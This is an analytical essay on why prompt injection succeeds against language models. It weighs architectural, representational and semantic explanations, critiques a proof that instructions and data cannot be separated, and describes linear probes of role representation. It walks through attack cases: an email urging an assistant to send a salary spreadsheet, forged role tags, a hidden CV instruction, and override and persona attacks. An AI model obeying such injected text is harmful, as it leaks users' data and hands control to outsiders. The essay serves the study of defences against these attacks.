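# Why prompt injection works on language models: structural and semantic explanations

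## What prompt injection is and what the rival explanations claim

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model, in which text from a less trusted source gains the authority of a more trusted one and changes what the model does. The attack is called indirect when the text arrives in material the model reads for its task, such as a web page, an email, a document or the output of another program. Developers have known of the problem since 2022 but have not eliminated it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, cite tests from May 2026 in which automated attacks succeeded in 11% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 25% against OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

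Researchers agree less about why the attack works. Some give a structural explanation, that nothing forces a language model to keep track of where a piece of text came from. Others blame the model's judgement, saying it misinterprets the text or wrongly accepts the request in it as legitimate. If the structural explanation is right, reliably labeling the source of each piece of text would solve most of the problem, whereas a model with poor judgement would still be deceived by a convincing lie even if the labels were perfect.

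### An email assistant and what it receives

A user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's inbox. The assistant can read the user's mailbox and files and can send mail. One message is from an address the user has never seen. Its writer mentions a supplier meeting and then, in the last line, asks the assistant to send him a salary spreadsheet from the user's files. A good summary would mention that request, perhaps with a warning. If the assistant sends the spreadsheet, the injection has succeeded.

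The user can easily tell the parts of this exchange apart on screen. The request is in one box, the summary will appear in another, and the emails stay in the mail program, each under its sender's name.

The model receives all of it as one string, divided by markers called role tags. The first tag opens the system section, where the developer has described the assistant's job and its tools. The next opens the user's turn, which holds the request. Then come a tag for the model's own reasoning, the call to the mail tool, and a tag for tool output followed by the text of all four emails. The last tag opens the assistant's turn, where the model writes its answer. Software adds the tags before the text reaches the model, and providers prevent users from typing them. Ye and colleagues explain that a typed imitation may reach the model broken up into ordinary characters. Apart from what training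 has fixed in its weights, the model has only this string to work from, so anyone who edits the string changes the model's only record of the conversation.

Role tags also indicate priority. Developers intend the model to prioritize system text over the user's text and to treat tool output as information rather than instructions. But in the example, a single tag covers the whole inbox, so the colleague's email and the stranger's email have the same label. A role tag therefore gives only part of a text's provenance (where it came from). The model has to work out the rest from sender lines and other ordinary text, which an outsider may be able to forge.

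### From tokens to hidden states

A model handles text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. By the middle of the stack, the hidden state reflects both the token and much of the text before it.

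Attention is the operation that brings in the earlier material. For each token the model scores the earlier tokens, converts the scores into weights, and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026), a proposal for a model with built-in source labels, gives the score in simplified form as

$$a_{ij} = \frac{h_i^{\top} h_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the hidden states of two tokens and $d$ is the length of those vectors. (Working models first multiply the hidden states by learned matrices, which makes no difference here.) No term in the formula stands for provenance. Two tokens with the same hidden states get the same score whether the user typed them or a stranger did.

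The model can still have information about where text came from. The tag in front of the emails also consists of tokens, and later tokens draw on it through attention, so it influences their hidden states. But the emails' own words influence those hidden states by the same route, and training alone determines how much weight each gets.

Researchers can use a linear probe to check what information hidden states contain. They collect hidden states for tokens whose properties they know, such as tokens inside user tags and tokens inside tool tags, and train a simple classifier to tell the groups apart using a weighted sum of the numbers in each state. If the classifier succeeds on new tokens, the hidden states contain the information in a form that is easy to read. Establishing whether the model uses that information requires evidence about its behaviour.

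### Origin of the term

In September 2022 Riley Goodside published examples in which he asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to translate a sentence containing an order to disregard the task. GPT-3 followed the order. A day later the software developer Simon Willison named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). He pointed out that developers built applications on GPT-3 by joining their own instructions and a stranger's text into one string, which is similar to the programming mistake that exposes databases to SQL injection. Willison later credited an earlier coinage to a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, who had written of "a prompt-injection attack" on 13 May 2022.

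Willison at first hoped for an interface with separate slots for instructions and data. A reader told him that one OpenAI model already had them, and that injections placed in the data slot still worked. By April 2023 he had come to think such a separation was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture. One can infer little from two slots at the interface about what happens once the text is inside the model. According to Ye and colleagues, GPT-3 users typed speaker names into their prompts by hand, and formal role tags inserted by software came with ChatGPT later in 2022. Prompt injection therefore predates these tags and continued after they were introduced.

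*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker with no access to the application could plant text where the model was likely to retrieve it, such as on a web page, or email it to someone whose assistant reads mail. Earlier discussion had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. The paper demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4-powered chat, code-completion tools and the researchers' own test applications. In the Bing sidebar, instructions on a page affected the model even when the user could not see them.

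Prompt injection does not depend on hiding the text from the user, because the model receives the tokens either way. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which classifies indirect injections, accordingly treats visibility as a property that varies between injections. It also excludes the user's own direct instructions from that category.

### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt by which a user gets a model to break its own safety rules. Many writers use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), for example, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan call it prompt injection when a user obtains dangerous instructions by asking for a fictional story. Willison had argued against this usage in March 2024, in the collected series *Prompt injection* (2025). He counts an attack as prompt injection only if somebody has joined trusted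 and untrusted text.

Jailbreaking and prompt injection still overlap. Willison notes that some applications put their safety rules in the system prompt, so a user who talks the model out of those rules is using text from one source to override text from another. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection only when the user's message imitates a more privileged role, such as the system prompt or the model's own earlier answers.

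Ordinary jailbreaks are weak evidence about why prompt injection works. The text comes from the user, the tag marks it as the user's, and the model may well represent it that way. The model errs in deciding whether to provide the content, and it can make that error even if it tracks the source of text perfectly. In the email case, by contrast, sending a spreadsheet is harmless, and the same sentence would be a proper instruction if the user had typed it. The content alone does not reveal the attack, which is why Willison warned developers that a detector trained on jailbreaks may let such an email through.

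Some of the best-known experiments on source tracking, including part of the work by Ye and colleagues, put forged model reasoning into a user's message and measure whether the model answers a harmful question. The source of the reasoning is in dispute there, but for the model to answer, its safety training also has to fail. The result therefore reflects two failures and applies to the email assistant only with caution.

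### Three explanations

The architectural explanation is that injection works because instructions and data share one input and one computation, with no enforced label of source. Willison describes the root cause as the mixing of both in one stream of tokens. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) goes further, concluding that developers cannot enforce the separation inside the model and so must enforce it outside. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues formally that, without enforced separation, no mechanism inside the shared computation can guarantee perfect prevention. This argument rules out only a guarantee of perfect prevention. A shared channel makes mistakes about source possible, but researchers still have to find out how often a trained model makes them and on which texts.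 Schneier and Raghavan, who also stress the shared channel, concede that nobody knows how much of the weakness is inherent in language models and how much comes from training.

The representational explanation fills part of that gap. Ye and colleagues argue that models infer a text's source from its style, its wording and what it says about its own origin, and that these cues outweigh the role tag. Their evidence comes from linear probes trained on role tags. They use the term "role confusion" for cases where the model internally represents a text as belonging to the role it imitates, whatever its tag. In the running example, the stranger's last line would succeed because it sounds like something a user would ask, and the hidden states of its tokens come to resemble those of real user text.

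The representational explanation is narrower than the architectural one and easier to refute. If a model with an ordinary shared input learned to follow the tags and disregard style, which is possible in principle, the representational explanation would be false of that model even though the architectural description would still be true. Ye and colleagues leave open how design and training might produce clean internal boundaries. Willison (2026), in a short note on their work also titled *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, took their results as confirmation that models cannot separate privileged from untrusted text at all, but experiments on a handful of models don't support so broad a conclusion.

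The semantic explanation starts from a different kind of email, such as one in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The email need not pose as the user or contain a hidden command. Whether the assistant should act on it depends on whether the approval is real, which the assistant can't determine from the email's source alone. If the approval is real, an assistant that ignores everything in emails will fail to do its job. Suppose the stranger in the running example had written that the finance director had cleared the spreadsheet for release. A model could correctly represent that claim as text from an outside email and still send the file.

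Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base their account on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. Their account also covers some cases that the representational explanation covers. For example, they treat a forged system tag inside an email as a false statement about the sender. The semantic explanation implies that a large share of attacks should still succeed when the model identifies the sender correctly, but the representational explanation does not explain those attacks.

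### Two ambiguous words

The structural explanation combines the architectural and representational explanations, and writers use "structural" for either one. When Ye and colleagues write that "the cause is structural", they mean that models do not robustly track the source given by the tags. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* uses the word for the missing boundary between control and data. Elsewhere, "structural" describes the format of a text, such as its headings, separators or imitation of a chat transcript. An attack that is structural in this last sense works through the text's appearance. Its success may be evidence for the representational explanation, but calling the attack structural does not establish that.

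"Semantic" covers two mistakes. A model may misread a text, or it may read the text correctly and misjudge whether the request in it is legitimate. An accident that Willison recorded in June 2024 shows the first. A chatbot that answered questions from software documentation began to talk as a witty gerbil, because the passage it had retrieved included a command to pretend to be one, given as an example of how to use the software. The model mistook a quoted example for a live instruction, though nobody had attacked it or tried to persuade it of anything. The architectural explanation fits the accident just as well. The quotation had entered the same string as the user's question, and a probe might have shown that the model represented the quoted command as user text, so a single success like this one rarely decides between the explanations.

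### What each explanation predicts

A better test is to make a controlled change, such as rewording the stranger's line while keeping its meaning and source the same. If the representational explanation is right, the injection should succeed more often when the new wording sounds more like a trusted role. A model that only misjudges legitimacy should respond about equally to all versions, because the request and the reasons for it are the same. The response of a model that misreads texts is harder to predict, because an awkward phrase could change how it interprets the line. The architectural explanation allows wording to matter but doesn't predict which wording will work.

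A second change moves the same words elsewhere, say from tool output into the user's turn. If style affects the model more than tags do, it should treat user-like text much the same in both places. If the model's response depends on its judgement, the move should affect the response wherever the right answer depends on who is asking, as it does with the spreadsheet.

The remaining test is a thought experiment about a model that knows the source of every token. Imitating a role should no longer fool this model, though on the semantic explanation false claims of approval still could. Attacks might also continue if the model represents a source correctly but fails to give it the proper rank, a possibility Ye and colleagues raise when they discuss earlier studies of behaviour. The architectural explanation allows this, because a shared computation does not force the model to act on what it represents.

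| Explanation | (a) Wording changes; source and meaning stay the same | (b) Role tag changes; wording stays the same | (c) Model knows every source perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architectural | Success may change; no prediction about which wording works | The tag may matter, with no guarantee | Attacks remain possible, since nothing enforces the ranking of sources |
| Representational | Success follows how much the text sounds like a trusted role | Little change where the wording already signals a role | Attacks that imitate a role fail |
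| Semantic | Little change, unless the new wording leads to a misreading | Change where legitimacy depends on who asks | False but plausible claims still succeed |

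## The argument from shared representation

Attacks that turn data into commands predate language models, and engineers have found fixes for some of them that work no matter what the attacker writes. The architectural explanation rests on the claim that a language model's design doesn't allow such a fix. Security writers have mostly argued this by analogy with older systems. In June 2026, Dewank Pant, Shruti Lohani and Avijit Kumar offered a proof in the preprint *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*.

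### How a database separates commands from data

Many applications keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. Suppose a mail program lets its user search for messages by sender. A careless programmer builds the query by attaching whatever the user types to a fixed command and sends the result to the database as one string. Because the string doesn't mark which characters the programmer wrote, someone who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change the command, perhaps so that it returns other people's mail.

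Programmers prevent this with a prepared statement. As the *Extended Query Overview* in the PostgreSQL database's manual explains, the program first sends the command with a gap where the sender's name belongs, and the database parses it, which fixes what the command will do. The program then supplies the name separately, and the database binds it to the gap. Because parsing has already finished, the database treats even a name full of SQL keywords as a name, and finds no messages that match it. According to the *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a security non-profit, a database queried this way always distinguishes code from data, whatever the user types.

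This guarantee covers only how the database reads a value. The database will still store a false address if a customer enters one. The guarantee also depends on the programmer knowing in advance what the program will do with the value. A user who asks an assistant to deal with their inbox has not decided what should happen to each message, and wants the assistant to work that out from the messages.

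### Why the same repair does not fit a language model

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned engineers that the resemblance between the two attacks is misleading. His example is a recruitment system that uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. As in SQL injection, data has become a command. But a database engine already processes commands and data differently, and a prepared statement enforces that difference. A language model uses every token the same way, to predict the next one, and no parsing step fixes the task before the model reads the CV.

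David C, a technical director at the NCSC, concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection. He sees current defences, such as training a model to rank instructions above commands it finds in data, as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks it. He suggests that engineers think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks that with a language model they can only reduce the risk and limit the damage.

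He describes the computation correctly, but a model that predicts the next token can still learn to tell instructions from data. If its training includes many conversations in which the assistant reports a command found in a document without obeying it, the model learns to predict that kind of answer. To do so reliably, it may have to represent the difference between a user's command and one in a document. The lack of a built-in distinction therefore doesn't show that the model hasn't learned one.

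Bruce Schneier's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) makes a similar argument using the telephone network. In the 1960s, a caller could get free calls from an AT&T pay phone by playing a 2,600-hertz tone into it, because the network carried control signals on the same line as voices. AT&T changed the tones and tried to keep them secret, but this type of fraud continued. Signaling System 7 fixed the problem in the 1980s by moving control signals to a separate channel. Schneier argues that nobody can yet separate data from control in a language model this way, because users want the data to affect what the model does. He overstates the case when he writes that models modify themselves in response to input, since a model's weights stay the same while it reads an email. But the email does change the hidden states and therefore the output, which is enough for his argument. He expects that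 a researcher will someday find a way to separate the two paths.

Schneier and Barath Raghavan later put the point in terms of tokens, writing in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025) that "no mechanism exists to mark token privileges". If developers put delimiters around untrusted text, attackers can add their own, and if developers train the model to follow a ranking of sources, attackers can claim a high rank.

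The point about delimiters is only partly true of role tags. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, relays AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's explanation that models generally reserve a token number for each tag. In Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, for example, the tag that opens the assistant's turn is token 32001. If untrusted text contains the same characters, they also become token 32001 and the forgery succeeds, unless the software is set to convert them into six ordinary tokens. Willison adds that many implementations get this wrong.

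Developers can mark tokens in a way that outsiders cannot copy, but how the mark affects the model still depends on training. In a database, by contrast, a bound value does not affect how the engine parses the command.

### The comparison with computer memory

Pant, Lohani and Kumar compare language models with the von Neumann design, used in most computers, which stores programs and data in the same memory. In a buffer overflow, an attacker supplies data that the processor ends up running as code. Researchers flagged the danger in the early 1970s, and containing it took about three decades. In 1998 the StackGuard compiler introduced a check for overwritten memory, and in 2003 AMD introduced processors that can refuse to run code from regions marked as data. Attackers found ways around both defences, and programmers have since moved toward languages that rule out the error. Pant and colleagues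 expect prompt injection to need a similar series of partial defences.

Pant and colleagues call the correspondence an isomorphism, though they also say it explains and motivates the theorem without forming part of the proof. The correspondence is loose where it matters most for a repair. A processor runs one instruction at a time from a known address, so the hardware can check that address first. Attention, which they pair with this mechanism, takes a weighted mixture of many tokens at once. No single moment exists when a token changes from data to instruction, so there is no obvious place for a similar check.

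### Semantic-Faithful Control

To prove anything, Pant and colleagues need a precise property that a secure model would have. They call it Semantic-Faithful Control. Let $s$ be the trusted text, such as the developer's instructions, and let $u$ be the untrusted text that follows it. The model reads the two joined together, $s\Vert u$, and assigns a probability to each action it could take. Call this set of probabilities $Y(s\Vert u)$. The symbol $\Pi_{\text{ctrl}}$ picks out the control decisions: whether to refuse, whether to call a tool, which policy to apply and whether to write to memory. The property requires that for any two untrusted texts $u$ and $u'$ with the same meaning,

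$$\Pi_{\text{ctrl}}\,Y(s\Vert u) = \Pi_{\text{ctrl}}\,Y(s\Vert u')$$

A model's control decisions may depend on what untrusted text means, but must not depend on how its writer encoded it. For example, the model may refuse a harmful question and answer a harmless one. But if it declines to send a salary spreadsheet when a stranger asks in plain English, it must decline with exactly the same probability when he writes the request in look-alike characters from another alphabet. Pant and colleagues' theorem treats two texts as equivalent if they differ only in this kind of encoding or in added meaningless strings.

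Pant and colleagues describe Semantic-Faithful Control as the minimum that an assistant with tools needs, but it doesn't closely match resistance to prompt injection. An assistant that sends the spreadsheet to anyone who asks, in any encoding, satisfies the equation, whereas one that declines 99.9% of the time for one encoding and 99.8% for another violates it, although an attacker gains almost nothing. Pant and colleagues don't address this difference when they move from the impossibility of perfect Semantic-Faithful Control to the impossibility of preventing prompt injection.

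The definition also doesn't address the semantic explanation. If the stranger falsely claims that the finance director has approved the release, that claim is part of the email's meaning, so a model that treats it as true has not violated Semantic-Faithful Control. The theorem therefore concerns only attacks that work through form, and the argument that models may always misjudge context is separate.

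### Untrusted text in the attention sum

The next step shows how untrusted text reaches a control decision. Consider the position at which the assistant is about to choose between writing a summary and calling the mail tool. Call it $c$. At each layer, attention computes a weighted sum over the tokens up to that point, and Pant and colleagues split the sum according to who supplied each token:

$$\tilde h_c = \underbrace{\sum_{j \in T} \alpha_{cj} W_V h_j}_{\text{trusted tokens}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \in U} \alpha_{cj} W_V h_j}_{\text{untrusted tokens}}$$

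Here $h_j$ is the hidden state of token $j$ from the layer below, $W_V$ is a learned matrix that selects what to pass on, and $\alpha_{cj}$ is the attention weight that position $c$ gives to token $j$. The weights add up to 1. If the emails in the right-hand sum receive a total weight of 0.2, the tokens in the left-hand sum receive the remaining 0.8. The layer then adds the two sums into a single vector, and the architecture has no label to show which part came from which sum.

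If untrusted tokens receive any weight, they enter the computation that produces the decision. Pant and colleagues point out that every useful model must give them some weight, because an assistant that gave an email no weight could not summarise it.

This part of the proof is sound, but it shows only that the email has some influence on the decision, not what kind. The email also influences an assistant that recognises the stranger's request as suspicious and warns the user. Splitting the equation by position also doesn't separate the sources of influence, because the hidden states of the email's words already carry information from the system text and the tool tag. That information may help the model keep track of the source.

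### The error in recovering provenance

If the architecture keeps no label for the source of a text, the model has to infer the source from hidden states. Pant and colleagues ask how well the best possible guesser could identify the source. Trusted and untrusted text are equally likely beforehand. The guesser sees one hidden state $Z$ and knows the probability of each state $z$ in trusted text, $p(z)$, and in untrusted text, $q(z)$.

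The best strategy is to choose whichever source makes the observed state more likely. The guesser is then wrong whenever the state came from the less likely source, which gives an error of

$$P = \tfrac12 \sum_z \min\{p(z),\, q(z)\}$$

The total variation distance between the two distributions is $\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac12 \sum_z |p(z)-q(z)|$. It equals 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no state occurs in both. The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half their difference, so the sum of the minima is $1-\mathrm{TV}$. Therefore

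$$P = \frac{1 - \mathrm{TV}}{2}$$

With TV = 0.9, the error is 0.05. For example, suppose that 90% of trusted states occur only in trusted text, 90% of untrusted states occur only in untrusted text, and the remaining 10% of each are the same ambiguous state. The guesser is always right about the unambiguous states. It meets the ambiguous state 10% of the time and is wrong in half of those cases, so its overall error is 0.05.

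An error of 5% is for a single hidden state, so it does not mean that 5% of attacks succeed. An email produces many hidden states, and the guesser may do better by combining them. An attacker, however, can choose words that make these states look trusted. Pant and colleagues extend the formula to whole sequences written by such an attacker. They expect the distance to shrink as the attacker gets more computing power, but this expectation is empirical and they do not prove it.

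The vectors that enter the first layer are certain to overlap, because the word "send" gets the same vector in the developer's instructions as in a stranger's email. To measure how much vocabulary the two kinds of text share, Pant and colleagues compared four public collections of system prompts with 50,000 user messages from UltraChat, a dataset of conversations. They repeated the count with three models' tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Between 61.5% and 82.3% of the tokens in the system prompts also occurred in the user messages.

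The paper also measures how much probability the two distributions share, which is the sum of the minima in the formula above. Half of that sum is the lowest possible error rate for guessing which distribution a single token came from without any context. The last column of the table gives this error rate, which does not appear in the paper.

| Tokenizer | Instruction vocabulary also found in user data | Shared probability | Best possible error from one bare token |
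|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 82.3% | 0.547 | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 | 65.7% | 0.517 | 26% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 61.5% | 0.519 | 26% |

Given these numbers, nobody can reliably tell where a single word came from. But a model doesn't have to identify the source from the word alone, because its later layers combine each word with its context. The argument therefore depends on whether the hidden states in those layers also overlap.

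### Overlap in the later layers

Pant and colleagues assume that contextual states overlap. They call this one of three mild assumptions and write that the main result does not need any of them. But their proof of the provenance formula uses the overlap assumption for every layer after the first, and the main theorem uses that formula. Without overlap in the later layers, the proof shows only that the starting vectors are ambiguous.

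The paper defends the assumption by arguing that a model with completely separate states for trusted and untrusted text could not process both in one space. This does not follow. A model could use a few of the numbers in a hidden state to record the source, and use the rest to represent content in the same way for both sources. Trusted and untrusted text would then never share a state, but the model could still compare an email with an instruction.

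A mathematical result gives a stronger reason for doubt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that models of the usual design almost surely give different hidden states to different prompts. Their proof treats a model as a smooth function of its weights. For any two prompts, the set of weight settings that produce the same final hidden state has no volume, just as a line has no area. Random starting weights fall outside that set with probability one, and ordinary training does not move them into it. The team also made billions of comparisons across six models and found no two prompts with the same hidden state.

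In these models, each hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its position, so the result applies at every position in the text. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that the proof holds under certain conditions, all of which GPT-2 meets.

Suppose the software marks roles with reserved tokens that outsiders cannot produce. The tokens up to any position then determine which role tag applies there. A system instruction and a piece of tool output are different sequences even when their words are the same, so their final-layer states differ. Since no state can occur under both tags, the total variation distance is 1 and the best possible error is 0. The assumption of overlap is therefore almost surely false for tags nobody can forge. Neither paper draws this inference, but it follows from the two together.

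That possibility does not by itself make a model secure. Total variation counts two hidden states as completely distinct even if the difference between them is too small to affect the model's behaviour. Nikolaou and colleagues recover a prompt from its hidden states by running the model on one candidate token after another until the result matches, which no model does while reading an email. They acknowledge that rounding the numbers in a model can also make different states coincide. Pant and colleagues point out that developers increasingly compress hidden states by rounding them to save memory, and that compression can never increase the total variation distance.

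In some cases, no model could identify the source of a text, whatever its architecture. If a stranger forges a colleague's name on the sender line of an email, the model receives the same string it would have received if the colleague had sent the same message. Identical strings produce identical hidden states, and a model can at best recover a source that its input records. The mail system would therefore have to check the sender before the text reaches the model.

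### Measured distance between hidden states

To support the assumption of overlap, Pant and colleagues ran 300 texts from each collection through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. At each of five layers, they averaged each text's hidden states into one vector. They then compared the two groups of vectors using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how much more alike vectors within each group are than vectors from different groups, and is 0 when the two distributions are identical. The MMD rose from 0.61 at layer 0 to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.89, 0.81 and 0.76, the last at layer 31.

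Pant and colleagues conclude that the model partly separates instructions from user text in its early-middle layers but cannot maintain that separation through to the output layers. But the provenance formula requires total variation, which MMD does not measure. If two groups of hidden states share no members but lie close together, total variation is 1 while MMD is small. An MMD of 0.76 is therefore compatible with complete separation.

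The paper's remark about compression shows how far total variation and MMD can diverge. Every layer of a model is a deterministic step, and a deterministic step can never increase total variation, so the total variation between complete sets of hidden states cannot rise from layer 0 to layer 8. The MMD between the averaged vectors rose by half over the same layers.

The two collections differ in content as well as source, and the measured distance may reflect either difference. System prompts describe an assistant's job, rules and tools, while the messages in UltraChat contain questions and tasks. Most of the distance might remain if someone typed the system prompts into the user's turn. A test of source would keep each text the same and change only its role tag. For the email assistant, it would be more useful to compare a user's request with the output of a tool, but neither collection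 contains tool output.

### What finite training cannot guarantee

A model with no built-in separation could still learn to treat all versions of a text alike, so the last part of the proof concerns whether training can guarantee this. A writer can express the stranger's request in very many ways, by respelling it, encoding it or adding meaningless characters, and training covers only a finite set of them. Pant and colleagues argue that correct behaviour on this set does not determine the model's behaviour on a version $u^*$ outside it, because the new version produces different vectors and nothing in the architecture forces the model to treat them like the old ones.

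The main theorem follows from this step and the earlier ones. Untrusted text enters the control decision, nobody can perfectly recover the text's source from shared representations, and finite training cannot cover every encoding. Therefore, no mechanism inside the shared computation can guarantee perfect Semantic-Faithful Control.

Because the model was not tested on $u^*$ during training, a correct response is not guaranteed, but the model may still give one. Similarly, a child who has practised a few hundred additions is not guaranteed to get the next one right, but she usually will if she has learned the rule. At the end of the proof, Pant and colleagues write that the required equality fails for $u^*$, but their premises support only the weaker conclusion that training does not ensure it. They cite adversarial suffixes as evidence of actual failures. These are meaningless strings that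 other researchers have used to make models answer questions they would otherwise refuse. The theorem alone does not show that any gaps exist, but those experiments show that some do.

The same reasoning applies to any system that learns from examples, including one with perfect labels. Pant and colleagues list ASIDE, which gives instruction tokens and data tokens different vectors, among the designs to which the theorem does not apply. An attacker cannot change the labels in such a model, but the model still learns how to respond to them from a finite number of examples. If finite coverage is a reason to distrust ordinary models, it is also a reason for some distrust of models like ASIDE.

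*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) uses a different argument to reach another worst-case conclusion, this one about wrappers, which are programs placed around a model to make prompts safe. If a wrapper preserves the model's usefulness and responds continuously to changes in the prompt, it must leave unchanged at least one prompt that lies exactly on the safety boundary. Under a further condition, some unsafe prompts near the boundary also stay unsafe. The result doesn't cover systems that can reject a prompt outright. It also depends on how far a prompt pushes the model past a safety threshold, regardless of who wrote the prompt, so it isn't evidence that prompt injection works because models confuse sources.

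### Five attacks on two models

Pant and colleagues also tested the behaviour of two models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2. They gave each model a system prompt for a financial service with strict rules about what to refuse, then sent it an ordinary investment question, alone and with each of five known attack techniques. One technique imitated an administrator's override, and others assigned the model a new persona or led up to the forbidden request gradually. Both models refused the harmful request in all five cases.

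Some answers still became longer or shorter, and some gained a warning or a differently worded refusal. Pant and colleagues acknowledge that these changes do not strictly violate Semantic-Faithful Control, since the decision to refuse stayed the same. They count the changes as evidence that untrusted text reaches the states behind the decision. But the attention equation already implied this for any model that reads its input, and a user would want a warning about a suspicious request. The experiment also doesn't test Semantic-Faithful Control, because adding an attack to a question changes the text's meaning as well as its appearance.

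Pant and colleagues measured hidden states only in Llama, yet they say that Llama and Mistral have identical internal geometry. The vocabulary overlap also differs between the two models, at 65.7% and 82.3%. They describe Llama as more heavily trained against attacks, and infer from the claimed match that safety training only patches over an architectural flaw. However, both models refused every attack, so the experiment found no difference in resistance to explain.

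Abliteration, a technique that removes much of a model's tendency to refuse by editing its weights, gives the argument further support. It serves as motivation and not as part of the proof, which is reasonable, since an attacker who can only send an email cannot edit the weights.

### What the architecture leaves open

Pant and colleagues recommend combining imperfect defences and restricting what a compromised assistant can do. They do not claim that a useful model must ignore its user or that all defences are equally ineffective. Their theorem does not apply if separate encoders process trusted and untrusted text, if the architecture blocks attention between them, or if a program outside the model decides which tools it may use.

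Within those limits, the theorem applies equally to every model with a shared input, whether attacks on it succeed once in a million attempts or every other time. It therefore cannot explain differences between models. In the tests of May 2026, for example, automated attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against Claude Opus 4.5, though the architectural explanation holds for both. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish their designs in full, so part of the gap could come from undisclosed differences in architecture. But even two models of the same design can differ in robustness if their developers train them differently.

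People also receive instructions and data over a shared channel. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* describes a drive-through customer who orders a burger and then asks for the contents of the cash drawer. Both requests arrive in the same voice through the same window, but the worker hands over only the burger because the worker knows who is speaking and what customers may ask for. The essay also describes a man who telephoned fast-food restaurants claiming to be a police officer and persuaded managers to strip-search their employees. The managers believed his false claim of authority, and a label reading "telephone call from outside" would not have corrected that belief.

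## How models represent who is speaking

Ye and colleagues built linear probes to measure how much a trained model confuses sources. The probes estimate which role each token's hidden state most resembles.

### Building a role probe

In ordinary conversations, role tags and writing style coincide. User turns are mostly questions and requests, while a reasoning model's private notes are clipped and analytical. A classifier trained on hidden states from these conversations to predict each token's role could therefore do well just by detecting questions, without picking up any effect of the tags. If it later classed an outside email as user text, nobody could tell whether the model represented the email that way or the classifier had merely detected a request.

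Ye and colleagues avoid this problem by training on text that belongs to no role. For each model, they take 250 passages from C4 and Dolma3, two large text collections used to train language models. They put a copy of each passage inside each of five kinds of tag: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The words are the same in every copy, so in their example snippet, "Beginners BBQ Class!", any difference between the hidden states for "BBQ" must come from the tag.

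The probe could still use position to identify the role. Many models put their reasoning before the answer in the assistant's turn, so assistant text starts later than other text. To even out the positions, Ye and colleagues insert random filler before the passages and discard the filler's hidden states. They also discard the tags' hidden states because they want the probe to learn how a tag changes the model's representation of the words it encloses.

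The probe at each layer is a logistic regression. For a token with hidden state $h$, it gives each role $r$ the probability

$$P(r \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_r^{\top} h + b_r)}{\sum_{r'} \exp(w_{r'}^{\top} h + b_{r'})}$$

where training sets the weights $w_r$ and the constant $b_r$. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the reasoning role "CoTness", after "chain of thought", and the probability of the user role "Userness". These are the probe's probabilities, so a reasoning score of 85% does not mean that the model is 85% sure of anything. The scores for all the roles add up to 100%.

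Ye and colleagues use a probe only if it accurately classifies new neutral text. It must also identify the roles in real, correctly tagged conversations, even though it was not trained on any.

### One conversation under three sets of tags

The main case study uses gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model whose weights OpenAI has published. A user asks it how to grow tomatoes, then asks where and when a beginner in Austin, Texas should plant them. Ye and colleagues ran the finished conversation through the model three times, changing only the tags, and averaged the scores from the middle layer.

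| Tags | Reasoning-style text scored as reasoning | User-style text scored as user | Assistant-style text scored as assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 74% | 96% |
| None | 83% | 75% | 92% |
| User tags around everything | 85% | 82% | 92% |

Removing the tags barely lowered the scores. Since the probe had learned only the effects of tags, the reasoning style must change the hidden states much as a reasoning tag does. Some cues are as small as a missing space. In gpt-oss-20b's format, reasoning starts directly after a tag, so an opening "The" has no space before it and is a different token from "The" in the middle of a text. Ye and colleagues found that the version without the space strongly raises the reasoning score on its own.

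Relying on style is reasonable when a conversation has no tags, because the model has little else to use. The run with user tags around everything is more troubling, because the model relied on style even when the tags conflicted with it. The reasoning-style text scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. Ye and colleagues conclude that style overrides the tag.

That run may have a more innocent explanation. People often paste chat logs into their messages, and a good reader would recognize both that a passage is an assistant's reasoning and that the user pasted it. The high reasoning score might reflect the kind of text in the passage, while another part of the hidden state encodes who sent it. The probe's scores across the roles must add up to 100%, so they cannot show both.

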